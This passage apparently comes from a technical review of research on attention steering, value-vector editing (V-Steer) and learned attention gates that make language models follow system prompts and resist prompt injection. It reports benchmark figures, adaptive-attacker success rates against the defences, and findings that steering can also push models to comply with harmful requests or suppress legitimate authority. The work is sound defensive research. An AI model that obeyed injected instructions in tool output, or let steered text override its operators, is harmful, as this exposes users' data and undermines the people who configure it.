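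PASTA produced some large gains. One test gave the model a short biography and asked for the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. Emphasising the instruction raised the proportion of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6% in LLaMA-7B, and from 28.8% to 91.5% in GPT-J, another model of similar size. But the proportion of GPT-J's answers that gave the correct occupation in valid JSON fell from 25.1% to 18.6%, because it read the biography less accurately even though it followed the format instruction more often.

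Another test by Zhang and colleagues is closer to a conflict between instructions. The prompt stated an old fact and a new one that replaced it, then asked a question. Emphasising the new fact raised the share of cases in which LLaMA-7B preferred it from 58.5% to 99.6%.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested Spotlight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, Spotlight raised the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% to 51%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%. On prompts with ten instructions, Llama 3.1 8B followed all ten 23% of the time with Spotlight and 16% without it.

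They also tested conversations of five turns, with the instructions only at the start. Accuracy fell by 18.2% over the conversation without steering and by 9.3% with it. This fits Li and colleagues' results and suggests that steering can counteract drift. In a separate test, the system prompt told the models to answer "I cannot answer" to questions on certain harmful topics. Spotlight increased how often the models gave this exact reply by 9.7% on average, and they still answered about as many harmless questions as before. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless question.

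*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* compares the three methods on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often the model followed the instruction.

| Instruction | No steering | PASTA | Spotlight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a given emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Answer as if seeking power or wealth | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Complete a sentence without toxic language | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
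| Answer factual questions correctly | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |

Steering helped with emotions, and InstABoost also helped with the power and wealth instructions. On the last two tasks, no method did better than the instruction alone, and the differences are within the margin of error. Extra attention to "answer correctly" can't supply a fact that the model lacks. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PASTA, because the researchers tuned the strength of the other two methods for each task and left PASTA's fixed.

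When InstABoost boosted an instruction to comply, the model also complied with more than half of a set of harmful requests that it had almost always refused. Steering strengthens whatever text someone selects, so it protects a system prompt only if the developer selects that text and an attacker can't add to it. None of these studies tested steering against instructions injected into web pages or tool outputs.

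### A theory of competing rules

The InstABoost paper also has a theory of why steering works, based on Logicbreaks, an idealised model of reasoning in which an attention step applies if-then rules to a list of facts. Some rules come from the instruction. The rest, which compete with them and can be useful or harmful, come from the user's message, other text and the model's earlier steps.

The theory assumes that all rules whose conditions hold have the same attention score, and that all other rules score so much lower that they hardly matter. Each applicable rule adds its conclusion in proportion to its attention weight. A fact counts as true if its total reaches 2/3 and as false if its total is 1/3 or less. The boost must also be small enough not to activate instruction rules whose conditions don't hold.

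Suppose $a$ instruction rules and $c$ competing rules apply, and we multiply the weight on each instruction rule by $m$. Each competing rule then receives $1/(am + c)$ of the attention instead of $1/(a + c)$. To erase an established fact, or to add one that the instruction doesn't support, a competing rule must therefore be stronger than before by a factor of

$$\frac{am + c}{a + c}$$

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and a fivefold boost, the factor is 8/4 = 2. With 99 competing rules, it is only 1.04, so the boost gives almost no protection of this kind in a long conversation.

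The paper proves a separate result for a competing rule meant to cancel something the instruction adds, and the difference between the two results matters for security. The table uses invented figures to apply both results to one instruction rule and three competing rules. It ignores the small amount of attention on rules that don't apply. The four rules share six units of influence, and an ordinary rule has a strength of 1.

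| Boost | Influence of the instruction rule | Influence of an ordinary competing rule | Strength needed to cancel the instruction | Strength needed to add something the instruction doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 5 times | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.56 | 0.89 |
| 10 times | 4.62 | 0.46 | 9.28 | 1.44 |

Suppose the instruction is to answer in English. A competing rule of ordinary strength can cancel the instruction if it isn't boosted, but after a fivefold boost, the rule would have to be more than four times as strong as usual to do so.

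Suppose a web page contains an order to forward an email, and the system prompt has no rule about forwarding. With a fivefold boost, the order still needs a strength of only 0.89, so an order of ordinary strength succeeds. A tenfold boost stops it, but also stops the model from using harmless details such as the user's name. This is because an ordinary rule's influence is now 0.46, below the 2/3 needed to establish a fact. In this theory, boosting can't block an injected order without also blocking useful information of the same strength, unless the instruction contradicts the order.

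The theory explains the damage from excessive boosting in the same way. The paper proves that the model keeps using harmless context correctly as long as each competing rule has enough influence to establish a fact by itself. If boosting reduces a rule's influence below that level, the guarantee no longer holds, and the model may follow the instruction while ignoring the question.

Real models do something similar. The researchers told Llama-3-8B to answer as if it felt sad and asked it to define art. With Spotlight's target at 0.2, it gave a sad definition of art. At 0.4, it only described feeling sad. In an example from Venkateswaran and Contractor, the model had to write one sentence containing the word "blue" and avoid investment advice, and the user asked which cryptocurrency was popular. Without steering, the model recommended Bitcoin and Ethereum. With a target of 0.1, it described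 a blue sky over a lake, which followed the instructions but didn't answer the question. With an extreme target, its answer was incoherent.

The paper gives a further proof that Spotlight can suppress useful context, but the proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention reaches the target. Under Spotlight's own formula, an instruction that starts at 0.05 with a target of 0.4 ends at about 0.30. The sad answer shows that such suppression does occur, but the proof overstates how soon it begins.

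The researchers also tested the theory on a small network trained to solve logic problems. With a larger boost, an attacker had to repeat the disruptive text more times to cause a failure. Even a boost of about 12-fold lowered accuracy on ordinary problems only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This is reasonable evidence for the theory in a setting built to resemble it. A full language model differs in that applicable instructions don't all receive equal attention, and many heads and MLP layers contribute to the outcome.

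### From control to cause

Steering experiments support the control claim fairly well. Raising attention to an instruction often makes a model follow it, across models of various sizes and several kinds of task. But, as the example of heads A and B showed, this doesn't mean that low attention caused the original failure. Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that low attention can contribute to such failures, and in their cryptocurrency example the unsteered model gave the instructions little attention.

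The theory behind InstABoost contains another case in which low attention isn't why an instruction fails. Before the boost, the instruction to answer in English and the rule that cancels it each have an attention weight of 0.25. The instruction fails because the other rule's conclusion counteracts it with equal strength. A fivefold boost to the instruction's attention still fixes the problem.

A large boost can also put the model into a state it never reaches on its own. Suppose that, without steering, a head gives the system prompt between 0.08 and 0.12 of its attention, whether or not the model obeys. PASTA would raise a share of 0.10 to 0.92. If the model then obeys, we know what happens at 0.92, but not whether the difference between 0.08 and 0.12 ever mattered. Spotlight's smaller boosts are better evidence in this respect, except in heads that normally give the instruction almost no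 attention.

To test whether low attention caused a failure, researchers could compare the failure with a similar case in which the same model succeeded without steering. For example, a chatbot told to reply in French might do so in the first round, when a head's attention share for the system prompt is 0.30, but reply in English in the eighth, when the share is 0.10. Researchers could raise the eighth-round share to 0.30, which takes a boost of about 3.9 times, and lower the first-round share to 0.10. If raising the share restores French and lowering it produces English, that is good evidence that the drop in attention caused the failure. If French returns only at a share of 0.70, steering is probably compensating for some other cause.

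A real version of this experiment would have to match the shares in many heads. It would also need a comparison that gives the same boost to an irrelevant passage of similar length. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effects of emphasising unimportant or adversarial text to future work. A further test would need to change the weights only at the position where the model produces its answer. Spotlight and InstABoost steer at every position and in every layer, so they also change the vectors that later layers receive. The model might then follow the instruction because those vectors contain more information about it, even if the extra attention at the final position makes no difference.

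None of the steering studies discussed here included this comparison. Interventions on value vectors and trained attention gates would need a similar comparison before their success could explain an earlier failure.

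## System prompt against user: tracing influence through value vectors

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, so an experimenter can change the values without changing the weights. V-Steer, a method from Zeng and colleagues, does this to make a model follow its system prompt when a user contradicts it. It first estimates how much each instruction adds to the answer through each head by multiplying the attention weight by the effect of the value vector.

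### Attention that carries little information

Attention sinks are the clearest case in which weights alone mislead. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. The paper argues that this keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much. In Gemma 7B, removing the marker made a one-word change to the prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model's internal vectors.

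They also examined a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker had the shortest, so the head copies almost nothing when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by this mismatch between a large share of attention and a small contribution, so the weights alone can't identify one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled heads one at a time in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Disabling the heads that attended most to the first token consistently had little effect. A sink's contribution isn't always zero, though. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding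 Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process other inputs as well as text, and found that the value vectors of sinks were shorter than others but still had structure.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT. They multiplied each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, had very large weights but contributed little, because the weight and the vector's length tended to cancel out (their rank correlation was −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although BERT gave them about as much attention. In a German-to-English translation model, the product of weight and length matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

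However, the length of a vector can't show which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. The vectors for "answer in English" and "answer in French" might be equally long but push the answer in opposite directions.

### Splitting one score between two instructions

Direct logit attribution measures the direction too. The model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $r$ that belongs to that candidate. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is one too, and head $h$ contributes

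$$r \cdot W_h o_h = \sum_t \alpha_{h,t}\,(r \cdot W_h v_{h,t})$$

where $W_h$ is the head's output matrix. The part in brackets is the effect of token $t$ per unit of attention weight, the quantity that was +4 for the English instruction in head A. Adding up the terms for the tokens of the system instruction, $S$, and those of the user instruction, $U$, gives one number for each:

$$\phi_h(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \alpha_{h,t}\,(r \cdot W_h v_{h,t}), \qquad \phi_h(U) = \sum_{t \in U} \alpha_{h,t}\,(r \cdot W_h v_{h,t})$$

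If $\phi_h(U)$ is larger, the user's instruction does more than the system's to raise the candidate's score directly through that head.

This calculation measures only direct contributions. If a head passes the French instruction to an MLP layer, which then raises the score of "Je", the calculation attributes the increase to the MLP layer and not the instruction. It also ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. Dividing everything by the same number wouldn't change which instruction contributes more, but the rescaling usually also gives some dimensions more weight than others, and that could.

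### Conflicts between roles in Llama

Zeng, V-Steer's lead author, had already used direct logit attribution on role conflicts in 2025. The prompts extended a benchmark from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark combines 100 ordinary tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt asks for at least 10 sentences and the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. Other pairs concern language, capital letters, length and the use of certain words. Each combination of task and pair is used twice, with the two instructions swapped between the system prompt and the user message, which makes 1,200 prompts. A program checks which instruction the answer follows.

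Geng and colleagues found that six models followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time, but followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of conflicts on average. They also found strong preferences unrelated to priority, such as all six models favouring lowercase over capitals. Such a preference could determine which instruction a model follows even if both received the same attention.

Zeng added up each instruction's contributions across all heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's to the first token of the answer in only 6.52% of conflicts. For comparison, Zeng put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority. The majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.01% of these cases.

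The two instructions pushed the token's score in opposite directions in 16.42% of the majority-minority conflicts and about a quarter of the system-user ones. The paper reports that the system instruction was the one supporting the token in 10.92% of cases, and the majority's instruction in 71.74%. The caption describes these two percentages as shares of all prompts, but 71.74% can't be part of 16.42%, so they are presumably shares of the cases with opposite directions.

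The 6.52% figure is close to the 6.8% of short conflicts in which Geng and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B obey the system prompt. This is consistent with direct contributions tracking obedience, but two similar averages don't show that the attribution predicts individual answers. Zeng's measure is also flawed because it divides each instruction's contribution by the sum of the two, which reverses the ranking when the sum is negative. If the system instruction contributes −3 and the user's +1, their shares are 1.5 and −0.5, so the system instruction appears to support the token more strongly, although its contribution was negative.

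### How V-Steer edits the values

V-Steer avoids this problem by comparing the contributions separately in each head. The model first reads the whole prompt, and the software stores every token's keys and values for reuse. V-Steer then takes the highest-scoring next token, such as "Je", and calculates $\phi_h(S)$ and $\phi_h(U)$ for it. It selects every head in which the user's contribution exceeds the system's by more than a set margin. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its answer using the edited values.

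In the Llama and Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues tested, several heads share each set of values. V-Steer edits the shared values if any head in the group qualifies, so it also affects some heads that don't qualify.

V-Steer makes its edit after the model has read the prompt, so the vectors at all the prompt's positions stay the same. Its effects must come from what the model copies from the two instructions while it writes the answer. Spotlight and InstABoost, however, also change how the model processes the prompt.

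For simplicity, suppose V-Steer applies its selection rule to the French score minus the English score. In head A, the French instruction contributes +0.5 to this difference and the English instruction −0.8, so V-Steer selects the head even though it favours English overall. After the edit, the English instruction pushes towards English by 2.8, while the French instruction pushes towards French by only 0.125. Head A's net push towards English outweighs head B's push towards French, so the model answers in English, as it did after the boost to head A's attention weight.

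The real method uses only the predicted token's score, which raises another difficulty. Suppose that in some head the system instruction adds 0.5 to the score of "Je" and the user instruction adds 0.6. V-Steer selects the head and changes these contributions to 1.75 and 0.15, which increases the direct push towards "Je" from 1.1 to 1.9. The answer can still switch to English if the edit raises the score of an English opening by more, but the selection rule doesn't check this. Such cases may be common, since Zeng found that, in total over all heads, the two instructions pushed the predicted token's score in the same direction in about three quarters of system-user conflicts.

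The first token can also be a poor guide to the outcome. "Je" shows which language the model has chosen, but an answer that begins with "The" could have four sentences or ten.

### Compliance with the system prompt

Despite these weaknesses, the edit changed the models' behaviour greatly. The table shows how often three models obeyed the system prompt on Control Illusion. The long prompts contain the same conflicting instructions within detailed descriptions. "Emphasis" means the system prompt includes a statement that the model must always follow the instruction.

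| Model | Short: unsteered | Short: emphasis | Short: V-Steer | Long: unsteered | Long: emphasis | Long: V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 10.8% | 18.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 74.2% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 83.2% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 74.9% |

When the system prompt also repeated the user's task, V-Steer raised compliance from 4–9% to 70–92%. For Llama-3.1-8B it reached 83.5%, about as high as the 80.3% that Geng and colleagues measured when the model had only one instruction to follow. Attention steering reached 58–79%, and V-Steer did better in every setting where Zeng and colleagues compared the two.

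The figures without V-Steer are identical to those in *Control Illusion*, so Zeng and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the tests. Small differences in software or scoring could affect the comparison, but not enough to explain gains of more than 50 percentage points.

V-Steer worked just as well in the other direction. Zeng and colleagues used it to suppress instructions attributed to a chief executive and strengthen those attributed to an intern. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the chief executive in 14.9% of short prompts, down from 42.1%. Like attention steering, the method strengthens whichever text someone selects.

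These models date from 2024, and some newer ones need less help. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that placing an instruction in the system prompt gave it extra authority in Gemma-4-31B (+0.45) and gpt-oss-20b (+0.20).

### Why emphasis didn't help

Zeng and colleagues compared the pattern of contributions across heads with and without the emphatic wording. The two patterns were nearly identical, so emphasis hardly changed which heads favoured the user. They think this is why defences that rely on wording give limited benefit.

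That conclusion is too broad, because other changes in wording work much better. Geng and colleagues labelled the two instructions constraints 1 and 2 and stated which had priority. With this guidance in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-priority instruction in 52.4% of conflicts, and Llama-3.1-70B in 79.7%, close to V-Steer's 83.2%. They note that labelling every instruction is often impractical, though V-Steer in its usual form also needs someone to locate both instructions.

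The labelled prompts would make a good test of direct logit attribution. If the contributions of many heads shifted towards the system instruction in the prompts where labelling worked, that would be evidence that these contributions help decide the outcome. If the contributions stayed the same while the answers changed, the labels would have to work in some other way.

### A broader benchmark

Control Illusion consists entirely of simple formatting conflicts. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a more varied benchmark of 3,538 examples. Its nine tasks cover formatting rules, language tasks such as extracting verbs, attacks on a password system, and tool use. Each task has a version where the instructions conflict, one where they agree, and a reference version with everything in a single message. The best open model tested scored 48% on the conflicting versions.

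The next table gives average scores on the conflicts. The reminder is a paragraph stating the order of priority, and HieraCRO is a method for training the model to respect that order.

| Model | Unsteered | Reminder | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder | HieraCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
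| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |

V-Steer helped all four models, but the gains varied by task. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with formatting rules in single-turn conversations rose from 14.5% to 77.1%. Resistance to attacks that try to make the model print "Access Granted" rose from 19.2% to 58.7%, but resistance to attacks that try to extract the system prompt rose only from 11.3% to 19.4%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that withholding information is harder to strengthen this way than following a specific rule.

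The tasks most like prompt injection, in which an attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's output, provide almost no evidence about whether V-Steer would stop an injection. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on them with and without V-Steer, but it also scored zero when the tool's output contained nothing that conflicted with the request. It scored 91% with everything in one message, so it evidently couldn't handle the tool format.

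A high security score can also be misleading. When Zeng and colleagues made the edit much stronger, resistance to the "Access Granted" attacks reached 90% on a small sample. They attribute such gains at extreme settings to incoherent output, since a model that writes nonsense won't print "Access Granted".

### Which heads matter

Zeng and colleagues tested the selection rule by applying the same edit to other sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the range of compliance across the four versions of Control Illusion and how often the model fell into repeating itself.

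| Heads edited | Compliance | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by V-Steer | 79–86% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 81–86% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 59–69% | 0.35% |
| Only those V-Steer didn't select | 5–16% | 0.38% |
| Selected using gradients | 79–86% | 0.02% |

Editing the unselected heads did little to improve compliance, which is evidence that direct logit attribution finds heads through which the edit can work. But the result also follows partly from the selection rule. In the unselected heads, the system instruction supports the predicted token at least about as much as the user instruction does. If that token starts a disobedient answer, strengthening the system instruction in those heads directly raises the wrong token's score.

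Editing every head gave slightly higher compliance than editing only the selected ones. The reason to select heads is therefore the lower rate of repetition, described in the paper as a 14-fold difference. If the rates cover all 4,800 prompts, editing the selected heads produced about one repetitive answer, and editing every head produced about 14.

The last row is relevant to the restriction to direct effects, because gradients also capture what a head contributes through later layers. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the two methods find essentially the same important heads. Their compliance figures alone aren't enough to support that conclusion, since editing all the heads produced similar compliance.

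### Costs to other abilities

A general knowledge test has no conflicting instructions to locate, so Zeng and colleagues measured side effects with a simpler version of V-Steer that strengthens the whole system prompt and suppresses the whole user message. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell from 66.1 to 57.6. The model also lost about two points each on IFEval and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Some loss was predictable because suppressing the user message also suppresses the question. Multiplying the user message's value vectors by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the drop on MMLU to 1.9 points, and the model still obeyed the system prompt in 60.6% of short Control Illusion prompts.

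The usual version of V-Steer also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on the IHEval examples where the instructions agreed, from 55.6 to 53.6. Its scores on the two password tasks fell more, by 8.6 and 7.5 points. A company that left V-Steer on all the time to resist attacks might therefore make ordinary logins less reliable.

V-Steer adds little running time. Llama-3.1-8B took 10.3 milliseconds per token without it, 10.4 with it, and 24.7 with attention steering, which has to compute the full table of attention weights at every step.

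### Weights or values

V-Steer's lead over attention steering might suggest that value vectors matter more than attention weights in these conflicts. The arithmetic doesn't support that, because multiplying a value vector by $m$ has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying its attention weight by $m$:

$$\alpha_t\,(m\,v_t) = (m\,\alpha_t)\,v_t$$

Unlike V-Steer, attention steering rescales all the weights to add up to 1 after its edit. Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the system instruction, 0.60 to the user instruction and 0.30 to other text. V-Steer's edit is equivalent to weights of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, which add up to 0.80. Attention steering with the same multipliers would divide these by 0.80, giving about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. With either method, the system instruction has 2.3 times the weight of the user instruction, and only the overall size of the head's output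 differs.

With a large attention sink, even that difference nearly disappears. If the sink takes 0.80 of the attention, the system instruction 0.02, the user instruction 0.10 and other text 0.08, the edited weights add up to 0.975, so rescaling them to add up to 1 hardly changes them. V-Steer's advantage may come from heads without a large sink, or from the strength settings that Zeng and colleagues chose for each method.

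Several of these results favour the usual explanation. In the example that produced "Je", attention concentrated on the winning user instruction, and attention steering alone restored the system prompt's authority in most conflicts. The value vectors add the direction and size of each token's effect, which V-Steer uses to choose heads. But none of the alternative selections was based only on which heads attended more to the user than to the system. If editing those heads worked as well as editing V-Steer's, the extra information about values would have made little practical difference.

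As with attention steering, the edit's success doesn't show why the models disobeyed. Shifting the balance between the two instructions 14-fold could overcome almost any cause, including a learned preference for lowercase.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to find the conflicting instructions from attention alone. Their variant, V-Auto, sorts the heads of one layer into two groups according to where they attend from the last position. For each group, it finds the shortest stretch of text that receives most of the group's attention, then applies V-Steer to the two stretches. On Control Illusion, compliance with V-Auto was between 29% and 58%, compared with 49% to 89% when V-Steer used the entire system and user messages. The grouping was crude, and weighting the heads by how informative they are, as AT2 does, might locate the instructions better.

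## Learned attention gates as a defence against prompt injection

Researchers choose the multipliers by hand in attention steering and V-Steer, but Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) set them by training in *Heads of Security*. They gave every attention head a few gates, numbers that scale its attention to text from different sources, and trained only those numbers on examples of prompt injection. Their goal is instruction-data separation, the rule that a model may read and analyse untrusted text but not obey it. An assistant following this rule could summarise an email containing an order to forward messages, and mention the order, without forwarding anything.

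### How a gate changes attention

The software that runs the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or template. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are normally trusted, while tool output is untrusted. Template tokens are the markers between messages, including the opening token that often acts as an attention sink. The label depends only on where the text came from, so the model doesn't have to work out which text to trust.

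Suppose a head is gathering information for a token with label $c$. Its gated attention weight on token $t$, which has label $c_t$, is

$$\tilde{\alpha}_t = \frac{G_{c,c_t}\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t'} G_{c,c_{t'}}\exp(q \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad G_{c,c_t} = \sigma(g_{c,c_t})$$

Here $g$ is the number that training adjusts, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a gate $G$ between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is the same as in attention steering.

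The table shows two hypothetical heads, J and K, in an assistant summarising an email that contains an injected instruction. Both heads start with the same attention weights.

| | User's request (trusted) | Email (untrusted) | Template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention before gating, both heads | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gates in head J | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Attention after gating, head J | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
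| Gates in head K | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Attention after gating, head K | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

No gate exceeds 1, but attention to the request still rises in head J because the softmax redistributes the attention removed from the email. Only the ratios between gates affect attention, so if every gate in a head were 0.5, the head's attention wouldn't change. A prompt whose tokens all had the same label would therefore normally be unaffected. But real conversations also contain template tokens, so the gates can have a slight effect even when a conversation has no untrusted text.

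Each head has nine gates, one for each combination of the attending token's label and the attended token's label. Tokens inside the email can therefore attend normally to each other, while the model's answer attends to the email much less. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so it has 46,080 gates. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, has a built-in attention sink that isn't a token, so each head has three more gates for the sink, and the model has 18,432 in total.

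The tests mainly compare the gates with SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions by adjusting its other weights. SecAlign adjusts 349 million parameters in Llama-3.3-70B and 38 million in GPT-OSS-20B. The gates are much more limited because they can only alter how much each head collects from each source. They can't write anything new into a value vector or change an MLP layer's weights.

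### Training the gates

Each training example contains a user's instruction, some data with an injected instruction, and two responses. The preferred response, $y^+$, follows the user, and the rejected response, $y^-$, follows the injection. Shilov and colleagues used a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

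where $p$ is the probability of a response in the gated model, $p_0$ is its probability in the original model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The quantity falls as the gated model becomes more likely than the original to follow the user and less likely to follow the injection. All the gates start at 0.73, so at first the gated model behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-OSS-20B, training went through about 16,400 examples once.

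This objective has no term for attention and doesn't favour any head. Training could have reduced attention to untrusted text everywhere, but it didn't, which is one of the more informative results.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The first tests used 100 harmful goals from InjecAgent. Shilov and colleagues tried a fixed set of attacks, then attackers trained through repeated attempts against a particular model. The table gives the success rate of the fixed attacks and of the most successful trained attacker in each case.

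| Model | Fixed attacks | Trained attackers, highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0% | 1% |

If it had been tested only on the fixed attacks, GPT-OSS-20B would have seemed perfectly secure without any defence. A real attacker can keep changing the attack until it works, so testing with fixed attacks isn't enough to show that a defence is secure.

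The gates did far better than SecAlign here, but 10% and 1% are best read as minimums, because a better way of training attackers might find weaknesses that this one missed. The most successful attacker against the gated GPT-OSS-20B had trained against the SecAlign version. An attacker trained directly against the gated model reached only 3%, and the researchers think this is probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much.

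A stronger attacker with full access to the model broke the gated GPT-OSS-20B in more than half of the cases on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent, after the researchers adapted its method to the gates. Reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign (2.6 to 2.7 times on AgentDojo, 3.2 to 3.6 times on InjecAgent). An earlier version of the attack, not adapted to the gates, succeeded in only 2% of the InjecAgent cases, so testing with that version alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it is.

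For Llama-3.3-70B, the same test took so much compute that the researchers ran only 20 cases. The attacker succeeded in 12 against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates. The difference between SecAlign and the gates is too small to rank the two defences.

### Effects on ordinary tasks

A model can also resist attacks because it fails at most tasks. ASIDE, a defence that alters the input vectors of untrusted tokens, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero. But GPT-OSS-20B with ASIDE completed only about 10% of the tasks, mostly because it had stopped calling tools. The gated models don't have this problem. The most strongly trained gated version of GPT-OSS-20B completed 60% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 54% for the undefended model.

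The gates also had little effect on ordinary questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defence, 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. The SecAlign version often answered one of the examples instead of the final question, but scored 54.0% when each example came in a separate message. In three-message conversations where the second message included untrusted data, the SecAlign version completed that message's task only 43% of the time, while the original and gated models stayed close to 100% throughout.

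Shilov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training examples each contain a single exchange. A method that adjusts millions of numbers can learn patterns that work only in that format, while one that adjusts tens of thousands of gates has less capacity to do so. This seems plausible, since both defences used the same kind of data.

The results on agents are less favourable. The table compares Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark.

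| Benchmark and measure | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed, under attack | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| AgentDyn: attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

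With the gates, the model fails nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete on *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first. The gates depend only on a token's label, and both this instruction and an attacker's are labelled "untrusted".

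Any defence that strictly enforced instruction-data separation would have this limitation, but it may not explain the whole loss. SecAlign is meant to enforce the same separation, yet it completed more AgentDyn tasks than the undefended model. Perhaps it enforces the separation less strictly, which would fit its higher attack success rate. AgentDyn's tasks are also about twice as long as AgentDojo's, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

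The strength of training also affects robustness and usefulness. Among four gated versions of GPT-OSS-20B, the most weakly trained completed 55.0% of the AgentDyn tasks when there was no attack, and attacks on it succeeded 8.9% of the time. The most strongly trained completed 41.7%, and attacks on it succeeded 0.9% of the time. The undefended model completed 58.3%. The paper's headline results for GPT-OSS-20B come from the most strongly trained version, which was the most robust of the four but completed the fewest tasks when there was no attack.

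### Reducing attention equally in every head

Shilov and colleagues tried a simpler defence on GPT-OSS-20B, reducing attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head, without training. In the table, the multiplier is the gate on untrusted text divided by the gate on everything else, and all figures are for tasks under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
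|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Every head, multiplier 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Every head, multiplier 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Every head, multiplier 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned gates, weakest training | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| Learned gates, strongest training | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

In one way, this crude method is better evidence for the control claim than the learned gates. Cutting attention to tool outputs to about a quarter roughly halved the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, and the model completed more tasks. The method used no examples of injections and no information about which heads matter, so its success can't come from anything the model learned in training.

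But with a multiplier of 0.04, the model completed almost none of the AgentDyn tasks, presumably because it could no longer use anything in the tools' output, including the injected instructions. Deleting that output would also have stopped the attacks. An intervention this strong shows that the injected text had to reach the answer through attention, which is true of any text in a standard transformer.

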